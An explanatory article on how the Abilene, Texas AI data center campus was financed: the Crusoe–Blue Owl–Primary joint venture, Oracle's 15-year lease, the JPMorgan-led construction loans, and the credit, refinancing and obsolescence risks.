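# Financing the Abilene Stargate campus: Crusoe, Blue Owl and JPMorgan debt

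## The companies, the Oracle lease and the first joint venture, to October 2024

The campus consists of eight data center buildings outside Abilene, Texas, with 1.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity, about as much as a large city uses. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the developer Crusoe, funds managed by Blue Owl Capital and a small firm called Primary Digital Infrastructure raised about $15 billion to build it. About five-eighths of the money was loans led by JPMorgan Chase. Oracle leases the whole campus for 15 years, installs the chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI.

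### The parties

Lancium, a Texas energy company, supplies the land and the electricity connection. The developers have a ground lease from Lancium on the 900-acre site, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Under a ground lease, the tenant rents bare land and puts up its own buildings. Lancium originally planned to place very large electricity users beside wind and solar farms. In 2018 the only users that suited the plan were bitcoin miners, Lancium's president, Ali Fenn, told CNBC in a story carried by NBC DFW.

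Crusoe also began in bitcoin mining. Chase Lochmiller and a co-founder started it in 2018 to run mining computers on natural gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off at the well. The company later rented out AI chips as a cloud service, then began designing and building data centers. At Abilene it is the developer, operator and a part-owner. Investors valued it at about $30.9 billion in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026).

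Blue Owl is a listed New York asset manager with $192 billion under management in mid-2024. It invests through funds on behalf of institutions, insurers and individuals, so the stake in Abilene belongs mainly to the funds' clients rather than to Blue Owl's shareholders. Primary was founded only in 2024, but its founders had long careers in the industry. Bill Stein, its chief investment officer, used to run Digital Realty, one of the largest data center landlords, and David Ferdman co-founded another, CyrusOne.

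Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds and Primary hold the campus through a joint venture, which owns the buildings and borrows against them.

Oracle, long known for database software, is the tenant. The partners' announcements refer only to a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant", meaning one of the hundred largest US companies by revenue, with very large cloud data centers. But the Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas*, a list of data centers registered with the state's tax office, has eight Abilene entries with Oracle America Cloud Services as occupant. The owners on those entries are mostly companies with names such as Abilene DC 4, LLC, presumably subsidiaries of the joint venture. OpenAI does not appear on them. It is a customer of Oracle's cloud, and in a September 2025 fact sheet Oracle (2025) described the campus as computing that runs on Oracle's systems and that OpenAI uses to train and run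 its models.

### How the payments run

OpenAI buys computing from Oracle under long-term contracts. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that these contracts last five years and come to nearly $10 billion a year. Oracle pays rent to the joint venture, which the report estimates at a little over $1 billion a year for 15 years. The joint venture uses the rent to pay interest and principal to JPMorgan and the other lenders, and the owners keep the rest. OpenAI owes the joint venture nothing. Oracle would still owe the rent if OpenAI stopped paying, so the lenders' first concern is Oracle's credit.

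Under the original plan, Oracle would have sublet the site to Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier of computing, and Microsoft would have provided it to OpenAI, according to Raffetto's *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (2025). That was still the plan when the joint venture first raised money in October 2024.

The $15 billion pays for eight buildings with 32 data halls and for 300 megawatts of on-site power generation, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. It does not cover the computer chips, which are Oracle's expense. In May 2025 the Financial Times, quoted at length in Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 GB200s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, or roughly $100,000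 each. That number is consistent with the building plans, since Crusoe (2025) designed each of the eight buildings for up to 50,000 of them. The chips therefore cost well over twice as much as the buildings and power generation. They also become outdated much faster than buildings do, and the joint venture's lenders have not financed them.

The Abilene campus carries the Stargate name, but the Stargate venture did not fund it. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a $500 billion program of US data centers, at the White House in January 2025, seven months after construction began at Abilene. Its backers set up a company of the same name that year, and the Financial Times reported in May that it had not invested in the site. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, the Stargate company "doesn't really exist". They described the Abilene contracts as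 ordinary deals between OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe that Oracle had already booked.

### Why the lease came before the money

A half-built data center in West Texas is poor security for a loan because few companies could take over a gigawatt of AI capacity there if the tenant left. Older data centers are near big cities, where a landlord who loses one tenant can usually find another. A lender to a project like Abilene therefore has to consider who will pay the rent and for how long.

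Most of the former bitcoin miners who turned to AI around 2024 had no good choice of tenant. The big cloud companies could build their own data centers and had little reason to trust newcomers. That left the "neoclouds", young firms that rent out AI chips, many of which had weak credit ratings and could not sign a lease of ten years or more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that a developer generally needs seven to nine years to earn back the cost of a data center, while a neocloud's contracts with its own customers often last two or three years, and five at most. A loan against the income from those contracts could easily run longer than the contracts themselves.

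Oracle closed the gap by signing a 15-year lease. It had an investment-grade rating, meaning that the rating agencies considered a default unlikely. It had reasons to accept an untried landlord, since it could not build its own data centers, as its larger rivals did, and Microsoft had already leased the few suitable large sites in 2023 and early 2024. Between November 2023 and January 2025, Oracle committed to lease more than two gigawatts of capacity, more than anyone else in the United States. Abilene was the boldest of these commitments because Crusoe had never built anything like it.

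Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate Oracle's rent for both phases at $15 billion to $20 billion over the 15-year lease. At that rate, the rent would take 11 to 15 years to cover the $15 billion construction cost, before any interest. Either the rent is higher than they estimate, or the owners are counting on a renewal or a good sale price when the lease ends.

With a signed tenant, the project became a build-to-suit, a building made to the requirements of one tenant that has already committed to it. The developer no longer has to find a tenant, only to finish on time and on budget, and banks make construction loans to projects with that kind of risk. A construction loan runs for a few years, and the borrower draws it in stages as the work proceeds. The borrower normally repays it with longer-term money once the building is finished and the tenant has moved in. JPMorgan's loans for Abilene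 are construction loans.

The rest of the cost is equity, the owners' money. Lenders get their money back before the owners do, so the owners take the first losses. The Financial Times put the equity in Abilene at about $5 billion in cash, alongside $9.6 billion of loans from JPMorgan. If the joint venture drew all the loans and then had to sell the finished campus for $12 billion, the lenders would recover everything and the owners would get $2.4 billion, less than half of what they had put in.

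If the sale brought in less than the loans, the lender's ability to recover the shortfall would depend on recourse, the right to claim on a borrower's owners or guarantors when the project cannot repay. The borrower at Abilene is the joint venture. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), the firm advised the joint venture on the first loan and Blue Owl on the partnership. A lender without recourse could seize the buildings and collect Oracle's rent, but could not claim the other assets of Crusoe or of Blue Owl's funds. How much more JPMorgan could claim depends on what guarantees the owners gave. Meta's Hyperion data center was financed without recourse. According to slides from Columbia Business School, a separate company issued the bonds, and its bondholders have no claim on Meta's balance sheet.

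### From a bitcoin site to the first joint venture

Fortune (2026) reported that the site's developers first planned a cryptocurrency mining facility, then enlarged the design after ChatGPT set off the AI boom. The Texas Comptroller's list supports this account, since its oldest Abilene entries took effect in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared.

OpenAI was probably not the first AI company in line for the capacity. In July 2024, Elon Musk's xAI and Oracle ended talks on a server deal worth about $10 billion, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal* (2024), which relayed a report by The Information. Musk wanted a supercomputer sooner than Oracle thought possible, and xAI set out to build its own. Siegler identifies the abandoned project with Abilene. That may well be right, but BW Businessworld reported that Oracle also worried about the power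 supply at xAI's preferred location, which fits badly with Abilene because power was the site's main attraction. A source close to Oracle, quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle and Musk-owned xAI close talks on reported $10bn server deal*, instead emphasized that Oracle had already reassigned the capacity to another company.

Speed also won Crusoe the work, if Lochmiller's recollection is accurate. In *The Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Madrona, he describes a tender for the first 100 megawatts, enough for about one building. He says he was the 35th and last person called, and promised to finish in one year when the fastest competing bid was two and a half. Suppliers then quoted 100 weeks for a vital unit that distributes medium-voltage power to a building's transformers, so Crusoe made it in its own factory in 20 weeks. This is a founder's polished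 account, but it helps to explain why a large company would take a chance on a small one.

Construction of the first two buildings began in June 2024. Around the same time, Oracle signed its first contract, which SemiAnalysis estimates was for roughly 220 megawatts of computing capacity. On July 18, Crusoe and Lancium announced the project as a 200-megawatt data center, the beginning of a 1.2-gigawatt development (Crusoe, 2024). They mentioned a "multibillion-dollar investment" but did not name an investor or a tenant.

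On October 15, 2024, Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary announced a $3.4 billion joint venture (Crusoe, 2024). It covered the two buildings already under construction, with 998,000 square feet of space and 206 megawatts of capacity, or about $16.5 million per megawatt. A single network would link up to 100,000 AI chips. The tenant had leased all of the space long term and expected to start moving in during the first half of 2025.

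The partners called the arrangement a "fully funded forward takeout". In a forward takeout, an investor commits before a building is finished to buy it or to replace the developer's funding. Developers like the arrangement because they know during construction that they will recover their own money for the next project. Stein described Primary's business as buying finished, tenanted data centers from developers to free their money for new projects. At Abilene the investors came in much earlier, four months into construction and before the site earned any rent. They accepted some risk that the buildings would be late in return for a share of what was then one of the largest AI projects in the country.

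It is hard to tell how much of the first phase Crusoe kept, because neither the October announcement nor the May 2025 announcement of the second phase gives ownership shares. The October announcement lists Blue Owl's funds and Primary as joint sponsors, the parties that organize a project and put in its equity, and Crusoe as designer, builder and operator. The May 2025 announcement lists Crusoe as a sponsor too. Within a few months of the first deal, the joint venture borrowed $2.3 billion through JPMorgan, so most of the $3.4 billion did not remain the investors' own money.

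### What Primary did

Primary put in comparatively little capital. John Sheputis, its managing director and another of its founders, told Bisnow in May 2025 that "Primary essentially put the deal together." Primary gave Blue Owl, which was new to data centers, due diligence and a deal structure whose risks it could accept. It told Crusoe what it would need to secure a tenant and then the capital, and introduced it to both. The reputations of Primary's founders helped persuade Oracle, OpenAI and JPMorgan that Crusoe, an unfamiliar developer, could build at the promised speed.

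Sheputis had an obvious interest in telling it this way, but some evidence supports the account. Blue Owl's lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis credited Primary with having "facilitated and advised on the transaction". Data Center Frontier's *Blue Owl Builds a Capital Platform for the Hyperscale AI Era* treats the combination of a developer, a capital manager and a specialist sponsor as becoming standard for AI campuses. The property firm Newmark was also a go-between, advising the partnership in October 2024 and later working on the construction loan.

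Primary, which did some of Blue Owl's due diligence on Crusoe, also had a tie to Crusoe. The October announcement lists Stein as both Primary's chief investment officer and a "current Crusoe advisor". The claim about the tenant is the hardest to confirm. Sheputis told Bisnow in late May 2025 that Primary had not existed a year earlier, and Oracle signed its first contract in the middle of 2024. Primary can have had only weeks to influence that lease, unless its founders were advising Crusoe before they set up the firm.

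## The JPMorgan loans and the second phase, January to May 2025

The joint venture's first loan became public in January 2025, the same week as the White House announcement of Stargate. JPMorgan had lent $2.3 billion to build phase one, the two buildings that Crusoe had started the previous June. Bloomberg first reported the loan, and *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* (Coen, 2025) added some details.

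Newmark arranged the loan, which for a property broker means finding the lender and negotiating for the borrower. Kirkland & Ellis wrote that JPMorgan "arranged" it, which for a bank means setting the loan's terms and, often, recruiting other lenders. There is no sign of other lenders in January. IREI's *Newmark arranges $2.3b construction financing for 206MW build-to-suit data center* (2025), a reprint of Newmark's announcement, names JPMorgan as the provider.

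Coen compared the loan with a $600 million loan that a group led by Société Générale had made to another Blue Owl joint venture for a 50-megawatt data center in Chester, Virginia. The Abilene loan was nearly four times as large but slightly smaller per megawatt, at about $11 million compared with $12 million.

A registration with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation gives an idea of what the money bought. It covers the fitting-out of offices and a data hall inside a 484,960-square-foot shell owned by Abilene DC 1, LLC. Two shells of that size would total about 970,000 square feet, close to phase one's 998,000. According to the form, the tenant is not providing the funds, so the landlord pays for the interior as well as the shell. The work is estimated to cost $140 million, a small part of the $1.7 billion that phase one cost per building. The estimate presumably leaves out most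 of the electrical and cooling equipment.

### The May closing

The owners were already considering an expansion in January, a person familiar with the deal told Coen. Work on phase two started in March 2025, according to CoStar's *First Stargate data center project lands $7.1 billion construction loan* (2025), about two months before its financing closed.

The Information was first to report that JPMorgan would lend more than $7 billion, enough to make the project "fully funded". The deal closed on May 21, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). The loan was $7.1 billion of the $11.6 billion in debt and equity for phase two, and helped pay for six more buildings, which the owners expected to have running by mid-2026. About 3,000 people were working on the site each day, and Crusoe expected nearly 5,000 during phase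 two.

Newmark again acted for the borrowers, but this time JPMorgan led a consortium. The owners' announcement does not mention the loan. TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (2025) names Bank of America as another lender. It is weak evidence, because no other source names the bank and the article, a summary of an interview with Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, calls him "Chase Mason" in places. Bank of America's participation would be unsurprising, but JPMorgan is the only lender that several independent reports confirm.

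### Debt and equity in each phase

Loan-to-cost, the loan divided by the project's total cost, tells lenders what share of a project they are financing. The table uses the amounts that the companies and the trade press reported when each deal closed. Equity is the total cost minus the loan.

| | Phase one | Phase two | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total cost | $3.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $15.0 billion |
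| Loan led by JPMorgan | $2.3 billion | $7.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Implied equity | $1.1 billion | $4.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Loan-to-cost | 68% | 61% | 63% |
| Cost per building | $1.7 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |

The owners had to fund a larger share of phase two with their own money than they had for phase one. At phase one's ratio, the May loan would have been about $7.85 billion, so they had to put in roughly $750 million more equity. None of the parties has said why. One likely reason is that the May loan quadrupled the amount lenders had committed to a single site, with one tenant and a developer that had not yet finished its first building there. CoStar reported that the first two buildings were due for completion the following month.

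Cost per building, the safer comparison between the phases, rose in phase two. Cost per megawatt appears to have fallen from $16.5 million to less than $12 million, but probably only because the capacities were measured differently. Crusoe designed all eight buildings for the same number of chips, yet the published capacities work out at 103 megawatts per building in phase one and about 166 in phase two. Most likely, the 206 megawatts given for phase one are the power available to the computers, while the 1.2 gigawatts for the whole campus include cooling and other needs.

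### Totals that do not match

The owners' $15 billion venture covers both phases, although Commercial Observer wrote that they formed it for the second. The partners announced $3.4 billion in financing for phase one, while Bisnow put it at $4 billion. The partners' figure fits better, because adding the $11.6 billion for phase two brings the total to $15 billion, rather than $15.6 billion.

The two announced loans total $9.4 billion, but the Financial Times reported $9.6 billion. The newspaper's total, as Siegler quotes it, includes the $7.1 billion from May, which would make the January loan $2.5 billion. JPMorgan may have enlarged that loan after January, or the newspaper's sources may have counted a smaller credit line alongside it, but no published account explains the extra $200 million. By November 2025 the Financial Times had rounded the debt to "about $10 billion", in an article that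 The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). The article also gives the length of Oracle's lease as 17 years, without explaining why earlier reports gave 15.

The difference matters little to the lenders' position. With $9.6 billion of debt, loan-to-cost for the campus is 64 percent instead of 63.

The equity figures also differ. Subtracting the debt leaves $5.6 billion of equity, or $5.4 billion with the higher debt figure. The Financial Times' figure of about $5 billion, which DBTA's *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas* also relays, covers only Crusoe and Blue Owl. Rounding could account for most of the difference, and Primary's small contribution for some of the rest. Some of the apparent equity could instead be debt. The Financial Times wrote that JPMorgan had provided "the bulk of the debt financing" through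 the two loans, which could mean that other lenders made further loans. In that case, the owners would have less at stake than the table implies. But the phrase could equally mean that JPMorgan shared the two loans with other banks, as reports of a consortium suggest.

The largest mismatch is in the cost of the buildings. Coinlive, relaying a summary of The Information's report, put it at $1.4 billion for each of the eight, or $11.2 billion in total, which is $3.8 billion less than the project's budget. The budget also covers on-site generation, but a 300-megawatt gas plant normally costs only hundreds of millions of dollars. Interest during construction, fees and a reserve for overruns would close more of the gap, though probably not all of it. The $1.4 billion figure may be an older or narrower estimate. It is also close to phase two's $11.6 billion divided by eight buildings instead of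 six, which may be a coincidence. Nobody has published a budget that would explain the difference.

### How a construction loan pays out

JPMorgan and its partners did not pay out the full $7.1 billion on May 21. The reported size of some data center loans is the maximum the borrower can draw (S&P Global, 2026). By drawing the money in stages, the borrower avoids paying interest on cash it cannot yet use.

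The owners usually spend their equity first, so that they have something to lose before the lender's money is at risk. Some lenders instead let debt and equity go in together in fixed proportions. Once the loan is available, the borrower requests money about once a month and submits the contractors' bills for work done and equipment delivered. An engineer working for the lender checks that the work matches the bills. The lender also checks that the undrawn loan and any unspent equity will be enough to finish the building. If costs have risen and there is a shortfall, the owners must cover it before the lender pays out any more. Lenders commonly hold back a small part of each contractor's payment until the work is complete.

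Interest builds up only on what the borrower has drawn, usually with a small fee on the undrawn amount. An unfinished building earns no rent, so the budget normally includes an interest reserve, a sum set aside to pay the interest until the tenant starts paying rent. When the reserve is part of the loan, the borrower is in effect borrowing the interest too, and the debt grows each month even if no construction takes place.

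Spending the equity before drawing the loan reduces interest during construction. For a rough estimate, suppose that the borrower spends phase two's $11.6 billion evenly over 15 months, or about $770 million a month, and that the loan carries an illustrative interest rate of 7 percent a year. If the equity goes in first, it lasts almost six months, and interest during construction totals about $190 million. If debt and equity go in side by side from the start, the interest is about $310 million. Once the borrower has drawn the whole loan, each month without rent adds about $41 million in interest.

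Public information only partly shows how closely Abilene follows this pattern. The dates suggest that equity went in first. Crusoe had been building phase one for about seven months when the January loan became known, and phase two for two months when the May loan closed, so someone other than JPMorgan presumably paid for that work. The draw schedule, the size of any interest reserve and the conditions for each payment remain private. Any arrangement to use rent from the first two buildings to cover interest on the other six is also private, though this would have been possible if Oracle moved in on time.

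### What JPMorgan gains by sharing a loan

A $7.1 billion loan is very large even for a data center. The average loan in S&P Global's 2025 data was $1.2 billion, and the median was $40 million. Few banks would want to keep all of a loan like Abilene's, however good the tenant. Banks set an exposure limit, the most they will lend against one company's credit, and these loans count toward the limit for Oracle because its rent repays them. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* describes lenders reaching their internal limits on concentrated risk as such loans have grown.

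The standard answer is syndication, in which the arranging bank sells parts of the loan to other lenders. The arranger earns a fee on the whole loan but needs to keep only some of it. If it charged 1 percent on $7.1 billion, for example, it would collect $71 million. If it then sold all but $1 billion and passed on half a percent to the buyers, about $30 million, it would have roughly $40 million in fees for a $1 billion loan, before any interest, and room to lend to the next project. It would also remain the main bank to a group of companies that planned to borrow much more. But the arranger promises the money before finding buyers, and if they do not appear, it has to keep the debt or sell it at a loss.

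In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported that about 20 banks were providing the loan. Four lead banks had recruited the others and were about to sell the debt more widely. According to LexisNexis, the buyers in that second round would be additional banks and institutional investors. A loan can also have many lenders without such a wide sale. S&P Global cites a December 2025 loan to the data center company QTS in which 11 lenders provided $6.92 billion, almost the same amount as Abilene's May loan.

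Commercial Observer called the May loan a "balance sheet deal", which in property lending usually means that the lenders keep the loan on their own books instead of packaging it into bonds for investors. Several banks can share such a loan, and the same article attributes this one to a consortium. So JPMorgan shared the May loan with other banks by the time it closed, and the Financial Times' reference to "the bulk" of the debt suggests that JPMorgan took the largest part. The January loan seems to have been JPMorgan's alone, at least at first.

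There are no public reports that JPMorgan later sold either loan to a wider group of investors. This is some evidence that the banks kept the loans, since JPMorgan's efforts to sell parts of a later $38 billion package for other Oracle sites drew plenty of press attention. But banks can trade shares of a loan privately, and JPMorgan declined to comment on the May deal, so it is unknown how much of the Abilene debt it still holds.

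## Terms and risks once the money was committed, 2025

Some of the equity in Abilene comes from Blue Owl Real Estate Net Lease Trust, an unlisted property company. In its annual report for 2025, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the trust treats a stake in Longhorn JV, LLC as a significant subsidiary and attaches audited accounts of Abilene DC 1, LLC. Longhorn JV is presumably either the joint venture itself or a company through which Blue Owl's funds hold their share.

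The SEC generally requires separate accounts for a holding whose assets and debts a company keeps off its own balance sheet, once the holding exceeds 20 percent of the company's assets or income on one of the regulator's tests. Abilene was therefore probably a large investment for the trust. But a fairly small holding can exceed the income threshold in a year when the company earns little, so the trust had not necessarily put a fifth of its money into Abilene.

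The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation registration lists Abilene DC 1 as the building's owner. The company's accounts presumably cover some or all of phase one, but not the six later buildings or the $7.1 billion loan. Kirkland & Ellis's notices about the two phases give no rent, interest rate, maturity date, extension option or guarantee. The interest rates and repayment schedules below are assumptions and the rents are outside estimates, with none taken from the audited accounts.

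### What Oracle agreed to pay

Sacra's *Crusoe*, a profile by an investor-research firm, describes the company's data center leases as 15-year triple-net ("NNN") leases, under which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. Hom (2025), Blue Owl's chief investment officer for real estate, lists "long-term income certainty" among the attractions of such leases. If insurance or repairs at Abilene become more expensive, Oracle pays the difference and the joint venture's income stays the same.

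Long triple-net leases are common for large data centers. The property company Realty Income reported terms of 15 to 20 years in a Northern Virginia portfolio with investment-grade tenants, and called the annual rent increases in those leases customary. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated the Abilene rent at a little over $1 billion a year and at $15 billion to $20 billion over the lease. Similar annual increases would reconcile the two estimates, since a rent that started at $1 billion and rose 2.5 percent a year would total $17.9 billion. A rising rent would also leave the least room for debt payments in the early years, when the debt is largest.

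According to TBPN Digest, each building has its own long-term lease with the same customer. If so, rent probably starts building by building, before the whole campus is finished. The Texas Comptroller lists the occupant as Oracle America Cloud Services, presumably a subsidiary of Oracle. If that company signed the leases, its promise to pay is worth less to a lender than Oracle's would be, unless Oracle guarantees it.

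### Whether the rent covers the debt

Crusoe justifies the deal by arguing that Oracle's rent exceeds debt service, the interest and principal due each year, over the 15-year lease. This claim can be roughly tested, but it comes from TBPN Digest's error-prone summary of an interview with Chase Lochmiller, so the wording may not be his.

If the joint venture owes the full $9.4 billion and repays it in equal yearly amounts over 15 years, debt service would be about $1.00 billion a year at 6.5 percent interest and about $1.06 billion at 7.5 percent. The estimated rent, spread evenly, is between $1.00 billion and $1.33 billion a year. After debt service, the owners would have between nothing and $330 million a year left at the lower interest rate. At the higher rate, the result would range from a yearly shortfall of $65 million to a surplus of about $270 million.

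The claim is therefore plausible, but the margin looks thin. Property lenders commonly want rent to exceed debt service by at least 20 or 25 percent, which here would require rent of about $1.2 billion a year. Either the rent is near the top of the estimated range or the lenders expect slower repayment. If the joint venture paid only interest, at 6.5 percent, it would owe $611 million a year, which even the lowest rent estimate would easily cover, but it would still owe all $9.4 billion when the lease ended. Knowing that rent exceeds debt service is therefore little reassurance without also knowing how much of the loan the payments repay.

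Even at the top estimate of Oracle's rent, the owners would not recover their equity from the lease alone. Oracle would pay $20 billion over the lease, and repaying the debt at 6.5 percent interest would take $15 billion of that. The remaining $5 billion is less than the roughly $5.6 billion of equity invested. To earn 10 percent a year, the owners would have to sell the campus at the end of the lease for about $12.8 billion, or 85 percent of what it cost to build. If the buildings were worth nothing by then, the owners would need rent of about $1.74 billion a year to earn the same return.

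Sacra reports a much more optimistic projection for Crusoe's data centers, a ten-year return of 3.7 times the money invested. That return on all of Abilene's equity would be nearly $21 billion, but ten years of rent comes to at most $13 billion before debt payments. The projection may cover only Crusoe's own investment, which could earn more than its partners' through development fees or a larger share of the profits. Otherwise, it depends on a high sale price or on much higher rents than Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate.

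### Late or over-budget construction

Until the buildings were finished, the main risk was that Crusoe would not deliver them on time and on budget. According to Bisnow, Crusoe's leaders were still saying the week the May loan closed that they had never built anything close to Abilene's scale.

The owners lose first if costs rise, since they have to cover any shortfall. A 10 percent overrun on phase two would be $1.16 billion. Crusoe's previous big funding round, in 2024, had raised $600 million and valued the whole company at $2.8 billion, according to Sacra. Crusoe could not have covered such an overrun alone, so Blue Owl's funds would have had to put in more or the partners would have had to find another investor.

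Construction lenders usually ask for a completion guarantee, under which an owner promises to finish the building or pay what finishing it costs. This gives the lender recourse until the work is done, even when it has none afterward. A guarantee from Crusoe in May 2025 would have been limited by the company's modest resources. Crusoe announced a $3.9 billion funding round in September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*), but JPMorgan could not have counted on that money, because the round came after the date by which the owners had expected all eight buildings to be running.

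Delay costs less than an overrun, at least at first. If the 15-year lease on each building starts the day Oracle takes it over, a late start postpones the rent without reducing it, but interest continues in the meantime. On phase two's loan, fully drawn at 7 percent, a six-month delay would cost about $250 million, a little over 5 percent of the phase's equity.

A longer delay is more dangerous because build-to-suit leases often let the tenant cancel if the landlord misses a final deadline. The lenders could then have an unfinished building and no tenant, the outcome they relied on Oracle's lease to avoid. Early progress was good. Oracle's *Abilene, Texas Data Center*, a company fact page, dates the first AI workloads to less than a year after construction began, and Sacra dates Oracle's first deliveries of chip racks to June 2025. By then, JPMorgan and its partners had committed to phase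 two.

### Oracle's credit and OpenAI's payments

Once a building is open, the lenders depend on a single company for the rent. The rating agency KBRA described a milder version of this problem in a report on two CyrusOne data centers in Allen, Texas, where two tenants paid nearly 91 percent of the base rent. Bisnow's *CyrusOne Lines Up $1B CMBS Loan For 2 Data Centers In Allen* reports that KBRA warned of "binary default risk", meaning that with so few tenants, the property either collects its rent or loses most of it. KBRA took comfort from the tenants' good credit and from data center tenants' high rate of lease renewal. At Abilene, Oracle's credit offers similar comfort, but renewal rates offer less, because no AI campus of this size is old enough to have a record of renewals.

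A 15-year lease also protects a lender less than a 15-year Oracle bond would. Under US bankruptcy law, a bankrupt tenant can reject its lease, and the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to 15 percent of the remaining term, with a minimum of one year's rent and a maximum of three. Early in the Abilene lease, that would be a little over two years' rent, or $2.3 billion to $3 billion, against $9.4 billion of debt. The joint venture might not collect all of that, and the lenders would have to recover the rest of the debt by finding a new tenant or selling the buildings.

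OpenAI is a less direct risk to the lenders, since Oracle owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle. The rent is also small compared with Oracle's other commitments at the site. OpenAI pays Oracle an estimated sum of nearly $10 billion a year, and about a tenth of that would cover the rent.

Oracle is much more exposed. Five years of OpenAI's payments would bring in almost $50 billion. Subtracting the reported $40 billion for chips and five years of rent leaves $3 billion to $5 billion, before electricity, staff and the cost of Oracle's own borrowing. The lease then has ten years left, with $10 billion to $13 billion of rent still to pay, so Oracle needs OpenAI to renew or another customer to replace it.

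These risks are connected. OpenAI would be most likely to stop paying if demand for AI computing fell or investors stopped funding its losses. Oracle would then lose its largest customer at Abilene when other companies needed less capacity, and a lender that took over the buildings would need a tenant in the same weak market. In that case, Oracle's other businesses would protect the lenders more than the campus would.

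In some later deals, a stronger company guaranteed the debt. Google backed the senior loans, which are repaid first, in a $16 billion package for a Texas campus whose main user is Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*). Such a guarantor must pay the lenders if the borrower cannot. Oracle's obligation as a tenant, however, is to the joint venture, and it normally begins only once the building is finished.

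### Repaying the construction loans

JPMorgan's construction loans are likely to fall due long before 15 years of rent could repay them, so the joint venture will need new financing or a buyer for the campus. The refinancing risk is that new financing will be more expensive than expected or unavailable.

The table shows how higher interest rates would affect a new $9.4 billion loan, again repaid in equal amounts over 15 years. The last two columns assume that the new lenders would cap debt service at $1 billion a year, so that a rent of $1.2 billion would exceed it by 20 percent.

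| Assumed interest rate | Yearly cost of repaying $9.4 billion | Largest loan that $1 billion a year repays | Extra cash the owners must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $1.00 billion | $9.4 billion | None |
| 7.5% | $1.06 billion | $8.8 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 8.5% | $1.13 billion | $8.3 billion | $1.1 billion |

A rise of one percentage point in the interest rate costs only about $65 million a year if the lenders will still provide the whole amount. If they reduce the loan to keep their margin, the owners would have to come up with almost $600 million at once, even if Oracle had paid its rent every month and the buildings worked perfectly.

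Waiting to refinance could also hurt the owners, because fewer years of the lease would remain in which to repay the debt. If they refinanced three years into the lease, still owing the full $9.4 billion, and the new lenders required full repayment before the lease ended, repaying it over 12 years at 6.5 percent would cost about $1.15 billion a year. That is more than repaying it over 15 years at 8.5 percent. Lenders willing to leave some debt outstanding at the end of the lease would require smaller annual payments, but they would be relying on a renewal or the value of the buildings to recover the rest.

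Rising rates can also increase the borrower's interest costs before the loans fall due. Construction loans usually carry a floating rate, set at a fixed margin above SOFR, the US overnight interest rate. Each percentage-point rise adds $94 million a year in interest on $9.4 billion of debt. Borrowers commonly buy protection against a rise, and they often negotiate a right to extend the loan by a year or two if they meet certain conditions. An extension generally carries a fee, but it gives the owners time to wait out a bad market.

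If refinancing fails altogether, the owners could lose the campus to the lenders. The lenders would then have finished buildings and a paying tenant, which is a better position than having a half-built site. They would lose money only if the rent and eventual sale brought in less than the debt.

### Old chips and specialized buildings

Oracle bears the risk that the chips become obsolete. It bought them, and it owes the same rent even if a newer generation makes them nearly worthless. Over a 15-year lease, it will probably have to replace them at least twice to keep the campus competitive.

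Lenders to CoreWeave, one of the neoclouds, took on that risk in August 2026. CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years to buy computing equipment for customers whose contracts average about three years (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). In the loan's last two years, the lenders depend on renewals or on what customers will pay for aging chips. JPMorgan arranged that loan with the Japanese bank MUFG, but the Abilene construction loans do not expose it to the same risk.

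Changes in the chips could still affect the buildings. Crusoe designed Abilene around Nvidia's GB200, which gives off too much heat for ordinary air cooling, so water circulates over the chips in a closed loop. Later chips may need more power in each rack or a different cooling system. Under a triple-net lease, Oracle would probably pay for changes it wanted during its term. After the lease ends, the owners would have to pay for any changes or accept a lower rent.

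Data Center Frontier says AI campuses like Abilene are more like industrial capacity than conventional real estate. If Oracle left, the size of the campus could make it hard to find another tenant. TBPN Digest puts the total capacity of all data centers ever built in Northern Virginia, over three decades and for many tenants, at about 4.5 gigawatts. Abilene's owners would have to let more than a quarter of that amount at once. They could divide it among several tenants, but might have to rebuild parts of the site.

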